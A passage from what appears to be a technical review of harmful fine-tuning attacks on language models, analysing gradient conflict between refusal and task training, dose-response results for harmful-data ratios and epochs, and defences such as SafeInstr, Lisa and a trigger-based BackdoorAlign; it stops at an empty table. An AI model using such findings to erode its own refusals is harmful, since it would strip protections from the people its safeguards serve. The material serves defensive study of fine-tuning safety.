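A cosine does not measure how long the gradients are. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on two subsets of a collection of ordinary instructions, one with the longest gradients and one with gradients of medium length. The attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 18.4% with the first and to 5.8% with the second, even though the two subsets had nearly the same cosine with the direction back to the unaligned weights. The cosines were 0.119 and 0.104 in one matrix of the last layer, and 0.276 and 0.244 in another. Length is probably not the whole explanation either, because Bach and colleagues report that clipping long gradients did not solve the problem.

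### How few directions the safety gradient uses

The comparison with random vectors depends on how widely the gradients spread, and Zhang and colleagues measured this directly. The weights in a language model form matrices, so the gradient does too. A singular value decomposition splits a matrix into a sum of simple patterns, each pairing one input direction with one output direction, and assigns each pattern a strength σ called its singular value. The share of the gradient's energy in the k strongest patterns is

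share(k) = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (sum of all σ²)

For Llama-3.1-8B, the shares were:

| Patterns kept | Safety | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Mistral and Qwen models gave similar results. The top ten patterns contained 0.88 and 0.90 of the safety gradient, and between 0.32 and 0.48 of the task gradients. Zhang and colleagues conclude that refusals depend on a small safety subspace and tasks on a much larger part of the weight space.

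Part of this difference may come from the wording of the data. Each token in a batch contributes one pattern to the gradient of a weight matrix, and similar tokens in similar contexts contribute similar patterns. Refusals mostly repeat the same few phrases, while worked solutions to maths problems and the database queries that make up the code dataset vary much more. A set of short, repetitive answers about something harmless might therefore have an equally concentrated gradient. Without testing such a set, it is hard to tell whether the gradient is concentrated because the data concern safety or because they repeat stock phrases.

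Guo and colleagues checked for concentration differently, by measuring how much the gradients of separate examples agree. Among the 64 largest eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix, the largest accounted for 49% of the total for refusals and 27% for science questions. In the second-to-last layer, the figures were 72% and 22%. But they estimated that 8 directions mattered overall for refusals and 11 for science questions, a much smaller contrast than Zhang and colleagues found.

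If refusals all produce similar gradients, one of them may be enough to find the main directions. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing the output directions from a single refusal example, U₁, with those from a full batch, U_B:

φ = ‖U₁ᵀ U_B‖² / min(rank U₁, rank U_B)

The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The overlap φ is 0 if the two sets of directions are perpendicular and 1 if one set lies within the span of the other. It was above 0.8 across the layers of the Llama model. If each set contained ten directions in a matrix with 4,096 rows, the overlap expected by chance would be about 0.002, so one example seems to locate most of the subspace. This is useful to a provider because computing a safety gradient from one example at every step takes far less computation than using a batch.

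However, the single example could have a high overlap and still give the wrong sign for the inner product, which a provider needs to decide whether a user gradient conflicts with refusals. For instance, a gradient and its exact opposite span the same subspace, so their overlap is 1 even though their cosine is −1.

### Harmless tasks

Yi and colleagues found no conflict when fine-tuning on film reviews without harmful examples. Zhang and colleagues plotted the cosine at each training step for harmful examples, maths and code. It was strongly negative for harmful examples. For maths and code it was mostly negative, with occasional positive values. They also describe the cosine for maths and code as oscillating around zero and frequently dropping below it, which suggests that the average on harmless data was only slightly negative.

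Gao and colleagues fine-tuned on 2,000 film reviews with no harmful examples and found a negative inner product in a large fraction of the steps. They don't give a percentage, which matters because two unrelated gradients would have a negative inner product about half of the time. The fraction is evidence of conflict only if it is clearly above half.

Gao and colleagues used the same dataset of film reviews as Yi and colleagues, so the task cannot explain why their results differ. It could explain why the results of Yi and colleagues differ from those of Zhang and colleagues. Maths solutions and database queries are longer than one-word labels, and they train the model to do something quite different at the start of an answer, where most of the learning signal for refusals is found.

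Yi and colleagues also used a smaller model by default, Gemma-3-4B, while Zhang and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both used Llama-3.1-8B. No one has run the same measurement on both models, so the angle could differ between them.

There are better reasons to suspect that the conflict comes from the safety loss. The loss in *NeuronGuard* has three terms. The first trains the model to refuse as usual, the second trains it to refuse after the researchers have switched off the 5% of neurons in each layer most closely associated with harmful prompts, and the third keeps the outputs with and without those neurons similar. A model that already refuses reliably has little to learn from the first term, but refusing without those neurons is a new skill and may produce a large gradient. The conflict that Gao and colleagues observed might therefore be between film reviews and this new skill, and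 be weak evidence about the refusals the model already had.

The time of measurement could matter even with an ordinary refusal loss, because drift can produce conflict. In the same run, Yi and colleagues could have found no conflict at the start, and Gao and colleagues could have found it later.

But the simplest explanation is that the two groups summarised similar data differently. Yi and colleagues give one cosine for each harmful ratio, while Gao and colleagues count the steps in which the cosine is negative. If the cosine averaged 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.05 across steps, it would be negative in 34% of them. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it would be negative in 42%. Both groups could then be right about film reviews, because the gradients would conflict in a large fraction of steps but not on average. The results of Zhang and colleagues are harder to reconcile, since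 a cosine that is negative in most steps usually has a negative average.

Averages over a dataset also hide differences between examples. Guo and colleagues ranked ordinary instructions by how closely their gradients matched the gradient of harmful examples. Training on the least similar instructions weakened refusals less than training on a random selection did, but still weakened them a great deal.

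### Conflict in single attention heads

Averaging over weights can hide conflict as well. Cai and colleagues computed gradients before any training, from 500 harmful prompts and 500 questions from the general knowledge test MMLU. They restricted both gradients to the query matrix of each attention head, one of the matrices that determine which earlier tokens the head draws on. Each head then received a conflict score of

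(1 − cos) / 2

which is 0 for gradients that point the same way, 0.5 for perpendicular gradients and 1 for opposed ones. Converting the average score for each quarter of the heads back into a cosine gives the following values.

| Quarter of heads | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most conflict | −0.26 | −0.14 | −0.22 |
| Second | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
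| Least conflict | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.32 |

The two gradients conflict in about half of the heads. The average cosine over all heads is slightly positive in each model, between 0.01 and 0.05, which is close to what Yi and colleagues found on harmless data. This average differs from the cosine for the whole model, which would give more weight to heads with larger gradients. Still, it shows that a cosine near zero can result from considerable agreement in some parts of the model and considerable conflict in others.

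Cai and colleagues conclude that conflict is concentrated in a few heads, mainly in layers 10 to 25, and that the affected heads differ between models. This result depends on more than the angle, because they multiply the conflict score by a measure of the head's sensitivity, which is high if switching off the head changes MMLU accuracy a lot relative to its effect on refusals. Negative cosines are common, but the product is large in only a few heads.

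They then tested whether the location of the conflict matters by training on 10,000 examples, half harmful prompts and half harmless. In each run they updated one quarter of the heads and froze the rest. General ability is the average accuracy on two knowledge tests and two maths tests, and safety is the average share of harmful prompts the model resisted on three test sets. Each cell gives general ability followed by safety, in per cent.

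| Heads trained | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 / 67.2 | 76.9 / 57.3 | 35.5 / 50.1 |
| All | 36.8 / 90.6 | 49.9 / 88.7 | 26.1 / 73.0 |
| Quarter with highest combined score | 56.0 / 91.8 | 54.8 / 77.3 | 19.3 / 70.2 |
| Random quarter | 57.8 / 94.4 | 70.5 / 78.6 | 30.9 / 66.1 |
| Quarter with lowest combined score | 61.3 / 92.6 | 73.3 / 81.5 | 32.5 / 65.1 |

Training the lowest-scoring quarter of heads preserved more general ability than training the highest-scoring quarter in all three models, by 5 to 18 percentage points. But most of the improvement over training every head came from training fewer heads. On Llama, training a random quarter recovered 21 points of general ability. Choosing the lowest-scoring quarter instead added another 3.5 points but lowered safety by 1.8. The same choice added 2.8 points of general ability on Qwen and 1.7 on Mistral.

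Some of the lost ability also reflects a change in how the model answers. After all the heads were trained, Llama often skipped the working on maths problems and gave only a number, and it sometimes refused harmless ones. Its score on a set of school maths problems fell from 87.4% to 20.8%, a much larger drop than on MMLU.

Cai and colleagues repeated the experiment with heads sorted by angle alone, which tests conflict more directly. The quarter with the least conflict again kept the most general ability in every model, at 60.5% on Llama, 73.8% on Qwen and 33.1% on Mistral. The quarter with the most conflict kept 57.3%, 52.8% and 25.6%. But the quarters in between did not follow this pattern, and on Qwen the third quarter did no better than the first despite a slightly positive cosine. The angle also did not predict how much MMLU accuracy Llama lost for each point of safety it gained, with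 a correlation of −0.13 over the four quarters. Sensitivity alone predicted that loss almost perfectly on Llama but not on Qwen.

Cai and colleagues trained on safety data and measured the loss of general ability, whereas a provider trains on a customer's data and wants to preserve the model's refusals. The angle between the two gradients in each head is the same in both cases, so a small step on the customer's data in a high-conflict head should damage refusals too. The experiment didn't test whether freezing those heads would protect refusals over a full training run.

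A provider would also need a new map for each kind of task. When Cai and colleagues replaced the MMLU questions with 100 school maths problems, the lowest-scoring quarter of heads was no longer the best one to train. On Llama, training that quarter preserved 54.7% of general ability, compared with 62.1% for the quarter with the next-lowest scores. They attribute this to the sensitivity measure, because switching off one head rarely breaks a chain of reasoning even if retraining that head would.

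## Training runs with more harmful data or more epochs

The cosine between the safety and task gradients describes a single training step, but a provider deploys the model produced by many steps. Several groups have run fine-tuning many times, changing one setting between runs without modifying the gradients, and counted the harmful answers each final model gave.

### More harmful examples

Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 user examples, a mixture of film reviews and harmful prompts with compliant answers, and raised the harmful ratio from 0.05 to 0.25. They compared training without a defence, SafeInstr (which mixes refusals into the user data) and Lisa (which alternates between training on the user data and on the refusals). Both defences used 100 refusals at every ratio. Each cell gives the harmful score followed by task accuracy, in per cent.

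| Harmful ratio | No defence | SafeInstr | Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 34.9 / 94.4 | 3.1 / 94.2 | 13.1 / 94.0 |
| 0.10 | 51.0 / 94.2 | 16.7 / 94.4 | 26.8 / 94.2 |
| 0.15 | 53.0 / 94.5 | 24.2 / 94.5 | 36.5 / 94.0 |
| 0.20 | 54.1 / 94.4 | 32.7 / 93.8 | 43.3 / 93.9 |
| 0.25 | 53.8 / 94.0 | 37.5 / 94.3 | 44.5 / 94.3 |

Without a defence, the harmful score is already close to its ceiling at a harmful-data ratio of 0.10. SafeInstr at 0.25 has about the same harmful score as no defence at 0.05, so its 100 refusals had roughly the same effect as deleting four fifths of the harmful examples. Lisa reaches that score at 0.15.

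At a ratio of 0.05, the harmful score stayed low and flat throughout training, but at 0.25 it climbed steadily under both SafeInstr and Lisa. The final scores of 37.5% and 44.5% therefore depend partly on when Yi and colleagues stopped training, and would probably have been higher after a longer run.

The first-order theory predicts a flat curve at a low ratio and a rising one at a higher ratio if the threshold for raising the safety loss lies between those ratios. But Yi and colleagues measured the cosine at only one of these five ratios (it was −0.05 at 0.25), so we can't compare the two trends point by point. Because the number of refusals was fixed, the sweep also changed the balance between the datasets, from two refusals for every harmful example to two for every five harmful examples.

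These runs establish a dose-response relation, in which more harmful data produces more harmful answers when the model, the task and the size of the user's file are unchanged. They can't show that gradient conflict is the cause, because each extra harmful example also trains the model to comply, and that can damage safety whatever the angle between the measured gradients. For example, if the provider's refusals were all about theft and the user's harmful examples were all about weapons, the two gradients could be perpendicular. The model would still learn to answer questions about weapons, which would raise the harmful score if the test included them.

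The same experiment also tested PTST, a method that leaves the usual safety instructions out of the prompt when training on the user data and restores them when the model is in use. PTST doesn't train on refusals, so no safety gradient enters the update, yet its harmful score rose from 3.7% to 19.7% over the same range of ratios. The harmful score can therefore rise with the ratio even when two gradients don't compete within an update. At ratios of 0.10 and above, PTST also had a lower harmful score than SafeInstr, which did train on refusals.

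Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, found a similar trend on Llama3-8B with maths problems as the task. As the harmful ratio rose from 0 to 0.5, the harmful score went from 1.0% to 53.7% with SafeInstr, from 1.4% to 49.2% with Lisa, and from 2.2% to 71.3% without a defence. They then fixed the ratio at 0.1 and increased the user data and safety data together, so the number of harmful examples grew while their share stayed the same. The table gives harmful scores in per cent.

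| User examples | Harmful among them | No defence | SafeInstr | Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 1,500 | 150 | 38.7 | 9.8 | 7.2 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 55.7 | 17.4 | 8.8 |
| 2,500 | 250 | 63.2 | 11.3 | 11.3 |

At fixed weights, the average user gradient depends on the proportions of the data and not on the amount, so its angle with the safety gradient should be the same in every row. The harmful score without a defence nevertheless almost quadrupled. If the number of epochs was constant, the larger datasets meant more training steps, and the damage accumulated over them. For an undefended model, 250 harmful examples out of 2,500 were about as damaging as 300 out of 1,000, which gave 57.3%. With SafeInstr the same two mixtures gave 11.3% and 30.9%, so what matters more there is the number of harmful examples per refusal. (The SafeInstr score for 2,000 examples varied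 by about 10 points between repeats, so the dip after it probably means nothing.)

The size of the effect varies a lot between studies. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-4B on film reviews for 20 epochs and found that Lisa's harmful score rose only from 39.5% to 48.9% as the ratio went from 0.05 to 0.5. Their model had less safety to lose, because it gave harmful answers to 35.0% of the test prompts before fine-tuning, even after they had aligned it on 5,000 answers labelled safe. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same alignment step raised the harmful score from 55.3% to 78.6%, so these models are poor substitutes for the well-aligned ones that providers tune.

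*Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) fine-tuned five models on ordinary Alpaca instructions mixed with 1% to 9% harmful examples. Without a defense, attack success rates were high throughout. Alpaca alone can weaken refusals, as the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo showed, so without a run at 0% it is hard to say how much of this the harmful examples caused.

Some of the variation may come from the length of the answers in the customer's data. If the training code averages the loss over tokens, harmful examples carry more weight when mixed with one-word film-review labels than with maths solutions. Averaged over their five ratios, Yi and colleagues found undefended harmful scores of 49.4% with film reviews, 42.0% with news topics and 33.2% with maths. Ham and colleagues found the same order at a ratio of 0.1, with 41.7%, 26.8% and 19.5%. But Entesari and Fazlyab found the opposite on Qwen-3.5-4B, with 54.6%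 for film reviews and 63.7% for maths at a ratio of 0.5, so answer length can't be the whole explanation.

### Why task accuracy gives no warning

In the sweep by Yi and colleagues, task accuracy stayed between 93.8% and 94.5% while the harmful score under SafeInstr rose twelvefold. With 872 test sentences, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, so the accuracy differences are within sampling error.

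The accuracy test contains only film reviews, which are very different from harmful requests. A model can learn to answer both without confusing them, and even at a ratio of 0.25 it has 750 reviews to learn from. The models were also already good at the task. Before Entesari and Fazlyab trained them, Qwen-3.5-4B labelled 91.5% of film reviews correctly and the 9B version labelled 99.5%.

Accuracy drops on a harder task, but the drop is a misleading sign of harmful data. Ham and colleagues found that maths accuracy under SafeInstr fell from 44.4% to 39.8% as the harmful ratio rose from 0 to 0.5. When they filtered out the harmful examples before undefended training, accuracy fell by about as much, from 43.7% to 38.1%, and the harmful score stayed below 2%. The model lost accuracy because it had half as many maths problems to learn from, and the drop would give a provider no reason to suspect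 an attack.

Entesari and Fazlyab argue that fine-tuning on maths reveals a trade-off between accuracy and safety that easy classification tasks hide. At a ratio of 0.5 on Qwen-3.5-4B, undefended training solved 63.3% of the problems with a harmful score of 63.7%, and Lisa solved 29.0% with a score of 53.2%. Two other defences kept the harmful score near the aligned model's 35.0% but solved under 14% of the problems, fewer than the aligned model solved before fine-tuning on maths. A provider who chose the most accurate of these models would have picked one of the most harmful. On Qwen-3.5-9B, though, Lisa beat undefended training on both measures, so higher accuracy does not always come with more harm.

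### More epochs on the same data

Training for more epochs repeats the same examples, so the harmful ratio and the content of the data don't change. Zhang and colleagues trained for more epochs on three datasets: 100 harmful examples with no harmless ones, about 7,500 maths problems, and about 77,600 database queries, which they call code. They tested SafeInstr, Lisa and two other methods that add refusals. BackdoorAlign puts a secret trigger into the refusal examples and adds it to users' prompts after training. DeepAlign trains the model to refuse even after the first few tokens of a harmful answer.

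Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started with an attack success rate of 1.5%. The table gives its rate after 5, 10 and 20 epochs, in per cent.

| Method | Harmful data | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.5 / 97.6 / 100 | 7.6 / 9.4 / 14.5 | 28.5 / 36.4 / 45.0 |
| SafeInstr | 25.4 / 36.3 / 64.7 | 4.5 / 8.4 / 13.5 | 20.0 / 28.0 / 38.5 |
| Lisa | 12.0 / 26.5 / 55.8 | 4.2 / 6.4 / 11.9 | 14.8 / 21.2 / 32.4 |
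| BackdoorAlign | 10.0 / 15.4 / 46.3 | 3.4 / 5.9 / 9.0 | 12.6 / 18.5 / 28.9 |
| DeepAlign | 4.6 / 10.8 / 26.4 | 2.9 / 4.3 / 7.3 | 10.8 / 16.0 / 25.0 |

Every method got worse with every increase in training length, on all three datasets. The benefit of adding refusals also shrank. On code, SafeInstr cut the attack success rate by 30% relative to no defence after 5 epochs, but by only 14% after 20. On maths, the reduction fell from 41% to 7%.

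The number of training steps in an epoch differs greatly between the datasets. Zhang and colleagues used batches of 64 in their main experiments. If they did so here, five epochs are about 10 steps on the harmful data, 580 on maths and 6,000 on code. The rise per thousand steps was then about 5.6 percentage points for 20 epochs of undefended maths and 4.5 for 5 epochs of code, so the number of steps could entirely explain why code looks far more damaging than maths in the table. The harmful data did far more damage per step than either harmless task, with a rise of 94 points in about ten steps.

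Zhang and colleagues explain the erosion as a cumulative effect of the user gradient, which keeps pushing the weights away from the region where the model refuses. The results fit this explanation, but a large model may also have memorised its training refusals after 20 passes. Their loss and the safety gradient would then be close to zero, leaving nothing to protect the model's answers to prompts it has not seen. The angle between the gradients would have little to do with the failure. A plot of the refusal loss on both old and new prompts would help distinguish these explanations, but the published figures count only harmful answers to test prompts.

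Mistral-7B-Instruct behaved differently at first. Five epochs on purely harmful data with Lisa lowered its attack success rate from 23.6% to 18.5%, but the rate then rose to 29.2% after 10 epochs and 48.4% after 20. BackdoorAlign and DeepAlign also lowered the rate at first. A model that refuses unreliably has a larger safety gradient, so even when all the task data is harmful, the refusal examples can outweigh it until the model has learned most of what it can from them.

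Stopping training early is an obvious precaution, and on some tasks it barely reduces performance. After 5 epochs of undefended training on code, Llama already scored 98.3 out of 100 on word overlap with the reference queries. The next 15 epochs could add at most 1.7 points, but they raised the attack success rate from 28.5% to 45.0%.

Raising the learning rate also increases the amount of training without changing the data. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, a defence called constrained fine-tuning degraded sharply at higher learning rates when Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained on harmful examples. The learning rate doesn't affect the angle between the safety and task gradients at the first step, so the extra harm must come from how far the weights move and the gradients along their path.

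### A different safety weight

Varying the safety weight w keeps the examples and the number of steps constant, so no run trains on more examples of compliance than another. If the two losses did not compete, a long enough run would minimise both at any positive weight. When the outcome depends strongly on w, either the losses compete or the runs stop too early to minimise the loss with the smaller weight.

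Zhang and colleagues found a wide range of workable weights for code and a narrow one for maths. They count a weight as workable if the task still improves significantly and the loss of safety stays under control, and both criteria involve judgement.

The range for maths is probably narrow because fine-tuning improves maths less than code, even though maths does less damage to refusals in the epoch sweep. Five epochs of undefended training raised Llama's maths accuracy from 76.7% to 84.9%, while its code score rose from 26.4 to 98.3. A weight that lowered the task score by ten points would wipe out the improvement in maths but leave most of the improvement in code. The width of the range may therefore depend as much on how well the model could do the task beforehand as on the angle between the safety and task gradients. Because of the earlier contradiction about α, we also can't tell which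 of the two tasks needs more weight on refusals.

### More conflict with less harm

Ham and colleagues also recorded gradient conflict during whole training runs, which allows a more direct comparison. They trained an unaligned Llama3-8B on 1,000 safety examples and then 1,000 user examples, and in a separate run on both sets together. They measured conflict as the percentage of gradient comparisons that had a negative cosine, across the model's parameters and over 300 steps.

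| Harmful ratio | In sequence: harmful score | Conflict | Mean cosine | Together: harmful score | Conflict | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 3.4% | 0.574 | 0.9% | 35.1% | 0.110 |
| 0.1 | 48.1% | 3.5% | 0.551 | 2.0% | 36.8% | 0.099 |
| 0.3 | 78.2% | 3.5% | 0.531 | 4.3% | 40.8% | 0.073 |
| 0.5 | 79.8% | 3.5% | 0.525 | 15.7% | 46.0% | 0.039 |

When the model trained on both datasets together, conflict and harm both rose with the ratio of harmful data, as one would expect if conflict caused the harm. However, this joint training produced at least ten times as much conflict as the other procedure, along with a much lower harmful score and slightly better maths performance (45.0% against 42.7% at a ratio of 0.5). Ham and colleagues say that conflict destabilises joint training, but in their results any damage from conflict was small compared with the benefit of including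 refusals in the data.

The comparison shows that the amount of conflict is a poor guide to how much safety a model will lose, though less conflict might still have made joint training even safer. When training ran in sequence, the model forgot its refusals almost completely even though the average cosine never fell below 0.5. One possible reason is that the safety examples included harmless prompts with helpful answers. Learning those answers may have moved the weights in much the same direction as the user data did, masking the conflict between the user data and the refusals.

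## Alternating between the datasets and the failure to converge

Huang and colleagues built a defence, Lisa, that alternates between training on refusals and training on user data. Their study introduced the idea that training on both datasets can fail to converge, and it provides the most direct evidence of this failure. However, they attribute the failure to drift and did not measure the angle between the gradients.

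### Fewer refusal steps, more harmful answers

Huang and colleagues call plain alternation "bi-state optimisation". Each cycle takes K₁ steps on refusal data, then K₂ steps on user data, and each step uses the gradient of only one loss.

They aligned Llama2-7B on 10,000 safe answers from BeaverTails and reused the same answers as refusal data during fine-tuning. The user data was 5,000 examples, mostly film reviews, with 10% of them harmful by default. Fine-tuning ran for 20 epochs in batches of five, or 20,000 steps. The initial alignment was weak, with a harmful score of 33.9% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning without a defence raised the score to 51.6%, so a defence had less than 18 points to recover.

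Huang and colleagues found that alternating between the datasets in equal blocks of 500 steps lowered the harmful score from 49.1% to 41.7% at a harmful ratio of 0.05, from 51.6% to 46.0% at 0.1, and from 52.8% to 50.7% at 0.4. (Their text gives the largest reduction as 4.2 points, but their table shows one of 7.4.) Training on refusals for half of all steps takes a lot of compute, so they tried other ways of dividing each cycle of 1,000 steps, at a harmful ratio of 0.1.

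| Refusal steps | User steps | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 34.0% |
| 900 | 100 | 37.3% |
| 700 | 300 | 42.2% |
| 500 | 500 | 46.0% |
| 300 | 700 | 46.4% |
| 100 | 900 | 48.4% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 51.6% |

Huang and colleagues write that training on refusals for fewer steps can raise the harmful score by up to 17.6%. That figure compares the top and bottom rows of their table, but the model in the top row never trained on the user data, so it is useless to the customer. Among the runs that used both datasets, the difference is 11.1 points.

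Part of that difference probably comes from the amount of training on user data. If every run lasted 20,000 steps, the model took 2,000 user steps with the 900/100 split and 18,000 with the 100/900 split. Undefended runs on smaller files help to separate this effect from that of the refusals. At the same harmful ratio, the harmful score was 44.7% with 1,000 user examples (4,000 steps) and 51.0% with 2,000 (8,000 steps). The alternating run with an equal split scored 46.0% after about 10,000 user steps, so the refusals lowered the score by at least five points there. The 900/100 run had fewer user steps than any of the undefended runs, so these results don't show what it would have scored without refusals.

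The split also acts as a safety weight. If the weights move little during a cycle, the gradients hardly change, and the whole cycle moves the weights by about

−η (K₁ · g_s + K₂ · g_u)

This equals K₂ steps of joint training with safety weight w = K₁/K₂. The table therefore covers safety weights from 9 down to 0.11, and one would expect harm to rise as the weight falls even if training were perfectly stable.

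### Three measurements and a conjecture

To find out why small shares of refusal steps work badly, Huang and colleagues tracked three quantities during training:

- the loss on the refusal data;
- the length of the summed gradient, ‖g_s + g_u‖, which is zero at a stationary point of the joint loss;
- the drift, which is the distance between the weights at the end of one block and the weights at the end of the block before it.

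With few refusal steps, the refusal loss rose steeply during training. The 900/100 split had the lowest refusal loss and the least drift, and it was the only split whose summed gradient kept falling to nearly zero. Huang and colleagues call the other splits' failure to approach a stationary point "convergence instability". They conjecture that a long block of training on one dataset moves the weights to a region that suits only that dataset, which they call "excess drift".

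The paper's abstract calls drift a probable reason for the instability, its introduction says drift appears to be the root cause, and its conclusion calls drift the cause without qualification. *Learning to Stay Safe* later described drift as the primary cause, identified through empirical analysis. But the evidence up to this point is a correlation across a handful of splits, and changing the split changes the number of refusal steps, the number of user steps and the effective safety weight as well as the drift.

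The summed gradient is also an awkward measure here because it weights both losses equally, while an unequal split does not. In the earlier one-weight example, with safety loss ½x² and user loss ½(x − 1)², giving the safety loss 1/9 the weight of the user loss leads to x = 0.9. The safety gradient is then 0.9 and the user gradient is −0.1, so their sum is 0.8 even though training has settled. A 100/900 run could therefore show a large summed gradient without being unstable.

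By the same reasoning, the 900/100 run should also have ended with a large summed gradient, but it didn't. If that run had settled, 9g_s + g_u was close to zero, and since g_s + g_u was also close to zero, both gradients must have been small. The model would then have fitted both the refusals and the user data, leaving little conflict between the gradients. This argument is approximate because AdamW rescales the gradients, and the run may not have settled after so few user steps.

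### Drift and gradient conflict

Alternating between the datasets can fail to converge even without noise. Suppose that, in the one-weight example, 500 steps on either dataset halve the distance to that dataset's minimum. If training alternates between 500-step blocks, the weight eventually moves back and forth between 1/3 after each refusal block and 2/3 after each user block, instead of settling at the joint minimum of 0.5. If the run finishes with a user block, the customer receives the model at 2/3, where the safety loss is 0.22, compared with 0.125 at the joint minimum. Much shorter blocks would bring both values close to 0.5.

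The same example shows why drift alone is a poor measure of harm. With blocks of 900 and 100 steps, the swing is 0.12 long whichever dataset gets the longer block. But the safety loss after the user block is 0.015 if refusals get 900 steps and 0.45, or 30 times higher, if they get 100.

In a model with many weights, the effect of a user block on the safety loss also depends, as with a single step, on the block's angle with the safety gradient and on curvature. Moving the weights the same distance can therefore raise the safety loss a lot or not at all. No refusal step corrects the weights until the block ends, which may be 900 steps later.

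Drift does imply conflict in one case, when the weights return to the same place after every full cycle. The movement in the refusal block then exactly reverses the movement in the user block, so the two accumulated updates have a cosine of −1. Huang and colleagues found that the weights still drifted considerably after 20,000 steps of plain alternation. Each block may have been undoing the last block's updates, or random batches may have kept the weights moving in unrelated directions. The cosine between the movements in successive blocks would distinguish these cases, but the published figures contain only distances.

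A direct test of the drift conjecture would keep refusals at one in ten steps but shorten the blocks, say to one refusal step and nine user steps. Huang and colleagues don't report such a test, but they do report a similar comparison with ordinary mixing. They mixed 1,000 refusals into the 5,000 user examples, so refusals made up about a sixth of each batch. At a harmful ratio of 0.1, the harmful score was 43.9%, lower than the 46.0% from equal blocks of 500 steps, where half of the training steps used refusals. This is some evidence that long blocks make refusals less effective, although the mixed run also repeated a smaller set of refusals more often.

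### The proximal penalty

Lisa, short for lazy safety alignment, keeps the alternation and adds a penalty for moving away from the last switching point. Let θ_t be the weights at the end of the previous user block. A cycle of the algorithm then works as follows:

1. Store θ_t as the anchor.
2. Take K₁ steps on refusal data to lower L_s(θ) + (ρ/2) ‖θ − θ_t‖². Call the resulting weights θ̃.
3. Replace the anchor with θ̃.
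4. Take K₂ steps on user data to lower L_u(θ) + (ρ/2) ‖θ − θ̃‖². The result is θ_{t+1}, the anchor for the next cycle.

The number ρ sets the strength of the penalty and is separate from the safety weight w. Optimisation researchers call a penalty of this kind a proximal term. Its gradient is ρ times the displacement from the anchor, so a plain step on user data becomes

θ ← θ − η (g_u + ρ (θ − θ̃))

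The added term pulls the weights back toward the anchor. The pull is zero when the block begins and grows as the weights move away, so the weights settle where it balances the user gradient, at a distance of ‖g_u‖/ρ from the anchor. Because the anchor moves at every switch, the penalty limits how far the weights travel in one block but not over the whole run.

Lisa adds little training time or memory. Huang and colleagues measured 125 seconds for a thousand steps with Lisa and 116 seconds with ordinary fine-tuning, and storing the anchor brought the extra memory to about 3 GB.

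### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Huang and colleagues prove that Lisa converges if ρ is greater than L, the smoothness constant. This constant limits how quickly a gradient can change, since moving the weights by a distance d changes either gradient by at most L · d. The proof follows the quantity

D = L_s(θ̃) + L_u(θ) + (ρ/2) ‖θ̃ − θ‖²

Every cycle lowers D by at least (ρ − L)/2 times the sum of the squared distances that the two switching points have moved since the last cycle. Because the losses are bounded below, D cannot fall without limit, so the distances moved must shrink toward zero. The theorem also assumes that the switching points have a limit. How flat D is near that limit determines whether the process ends after finitely many cycles, converges at a geometric rate, or converges more slowly.

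What converges to zero is the sum of the safety gradient at θ̃ and the user gradient at θ. Huang and colleagues describe the limit as a stationary point of the joint loss, but that would require both gradients at the same weights. The conditions for the end of each block imply that, in the limit,

g_s(θ̃) = ρ (θ − θ̃) and g_u(θ) = −ρ (θ − θ̃)

The two gradients are exactly opposed, and the remaining drift is their length divided by ρ. A stronger penalty (larger ρ) therefore reduces the drift for gradients of a given length, but the gradients remain opposed. In the one-weight example with ρ = 2, the switching points settle at 0.4 and 0.6. The safety gradient at 0.4 cancels the user gradient at 0.6, but the joint gradient at 0.6 is still 0.2. With ρ = 10, the user block ends at 0.52, much closer to the joint minimum.

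The theorem assumes that each block finds the exact minimum of its penalised loss, whereas the experiments run only 100 steps of AdamW on refusals. The default penalty of ρ = 1 also probably does not exceed L, as the theorem requires. Ham and colleagues estimated a local version of the smoothness constant on Llama3-8B and got 15.0 for ordinary joint training and 10.5 with their own method. Their estimate averages over parameters and concerns a different model, so the comparison is only rough, but it suggests that even ρ = 10 would be too small. Lisa could still converge, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, as the abstract wrongly claims it is. The one-weight example has a smoothness constant of 1 and converges for any positive ρ.

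Convergence does not guarantee safety. The theorem treats the two losses identically and would still hold if all the user data were harmful. In the one-weight example, no choice of ρ brings the final safety loss below 0.125, the value that ordinary joint training reaches.

### How much the penalty helps

In their main experiments, Huang and colleagues trained on refusals for 100 of every 1,000 steps and set ρ = 1. The table gives harmful scores as percentages, and its last row gives the average accuracy on film reviews.

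| Harmful ratio | No defence | Plain alternation | Lisa | Penalty without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.6 | 34.3 | 34.9 | 31.4 |
| 0.05 | 49.1 | 46.0 | 36.6 | 31.6 |
| 0.1 | 51.6 | 49.0 | 40.2 | 32.3 |
| 0.2 | 52.5 | 50.7 | 42.6 | 32.9 |
| 0.3 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 43.6 | 34.1 |
| Average | 48.3 | 46.1 | 39.6 | 32.5 |
| Accuracy | 95.3 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 87.0 |

Huang and colleagues report that Lisa improves on plain alternation by up to 6.54 points, but that figure is the average over the five ratios. The largest improvement is 9.4 points, at a ratio of 0.05, and Lisa is slightly worse on clean data. The penalty also makes the harmful score depend less on the split. Across the five splits that use both datasets, the score ranges from 35.3% to 40.9% with the penalty, about half the spread without it.

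They then varied ρ at a harmful ratio of 0.1.

| Penalty strength ρ | Harmful score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
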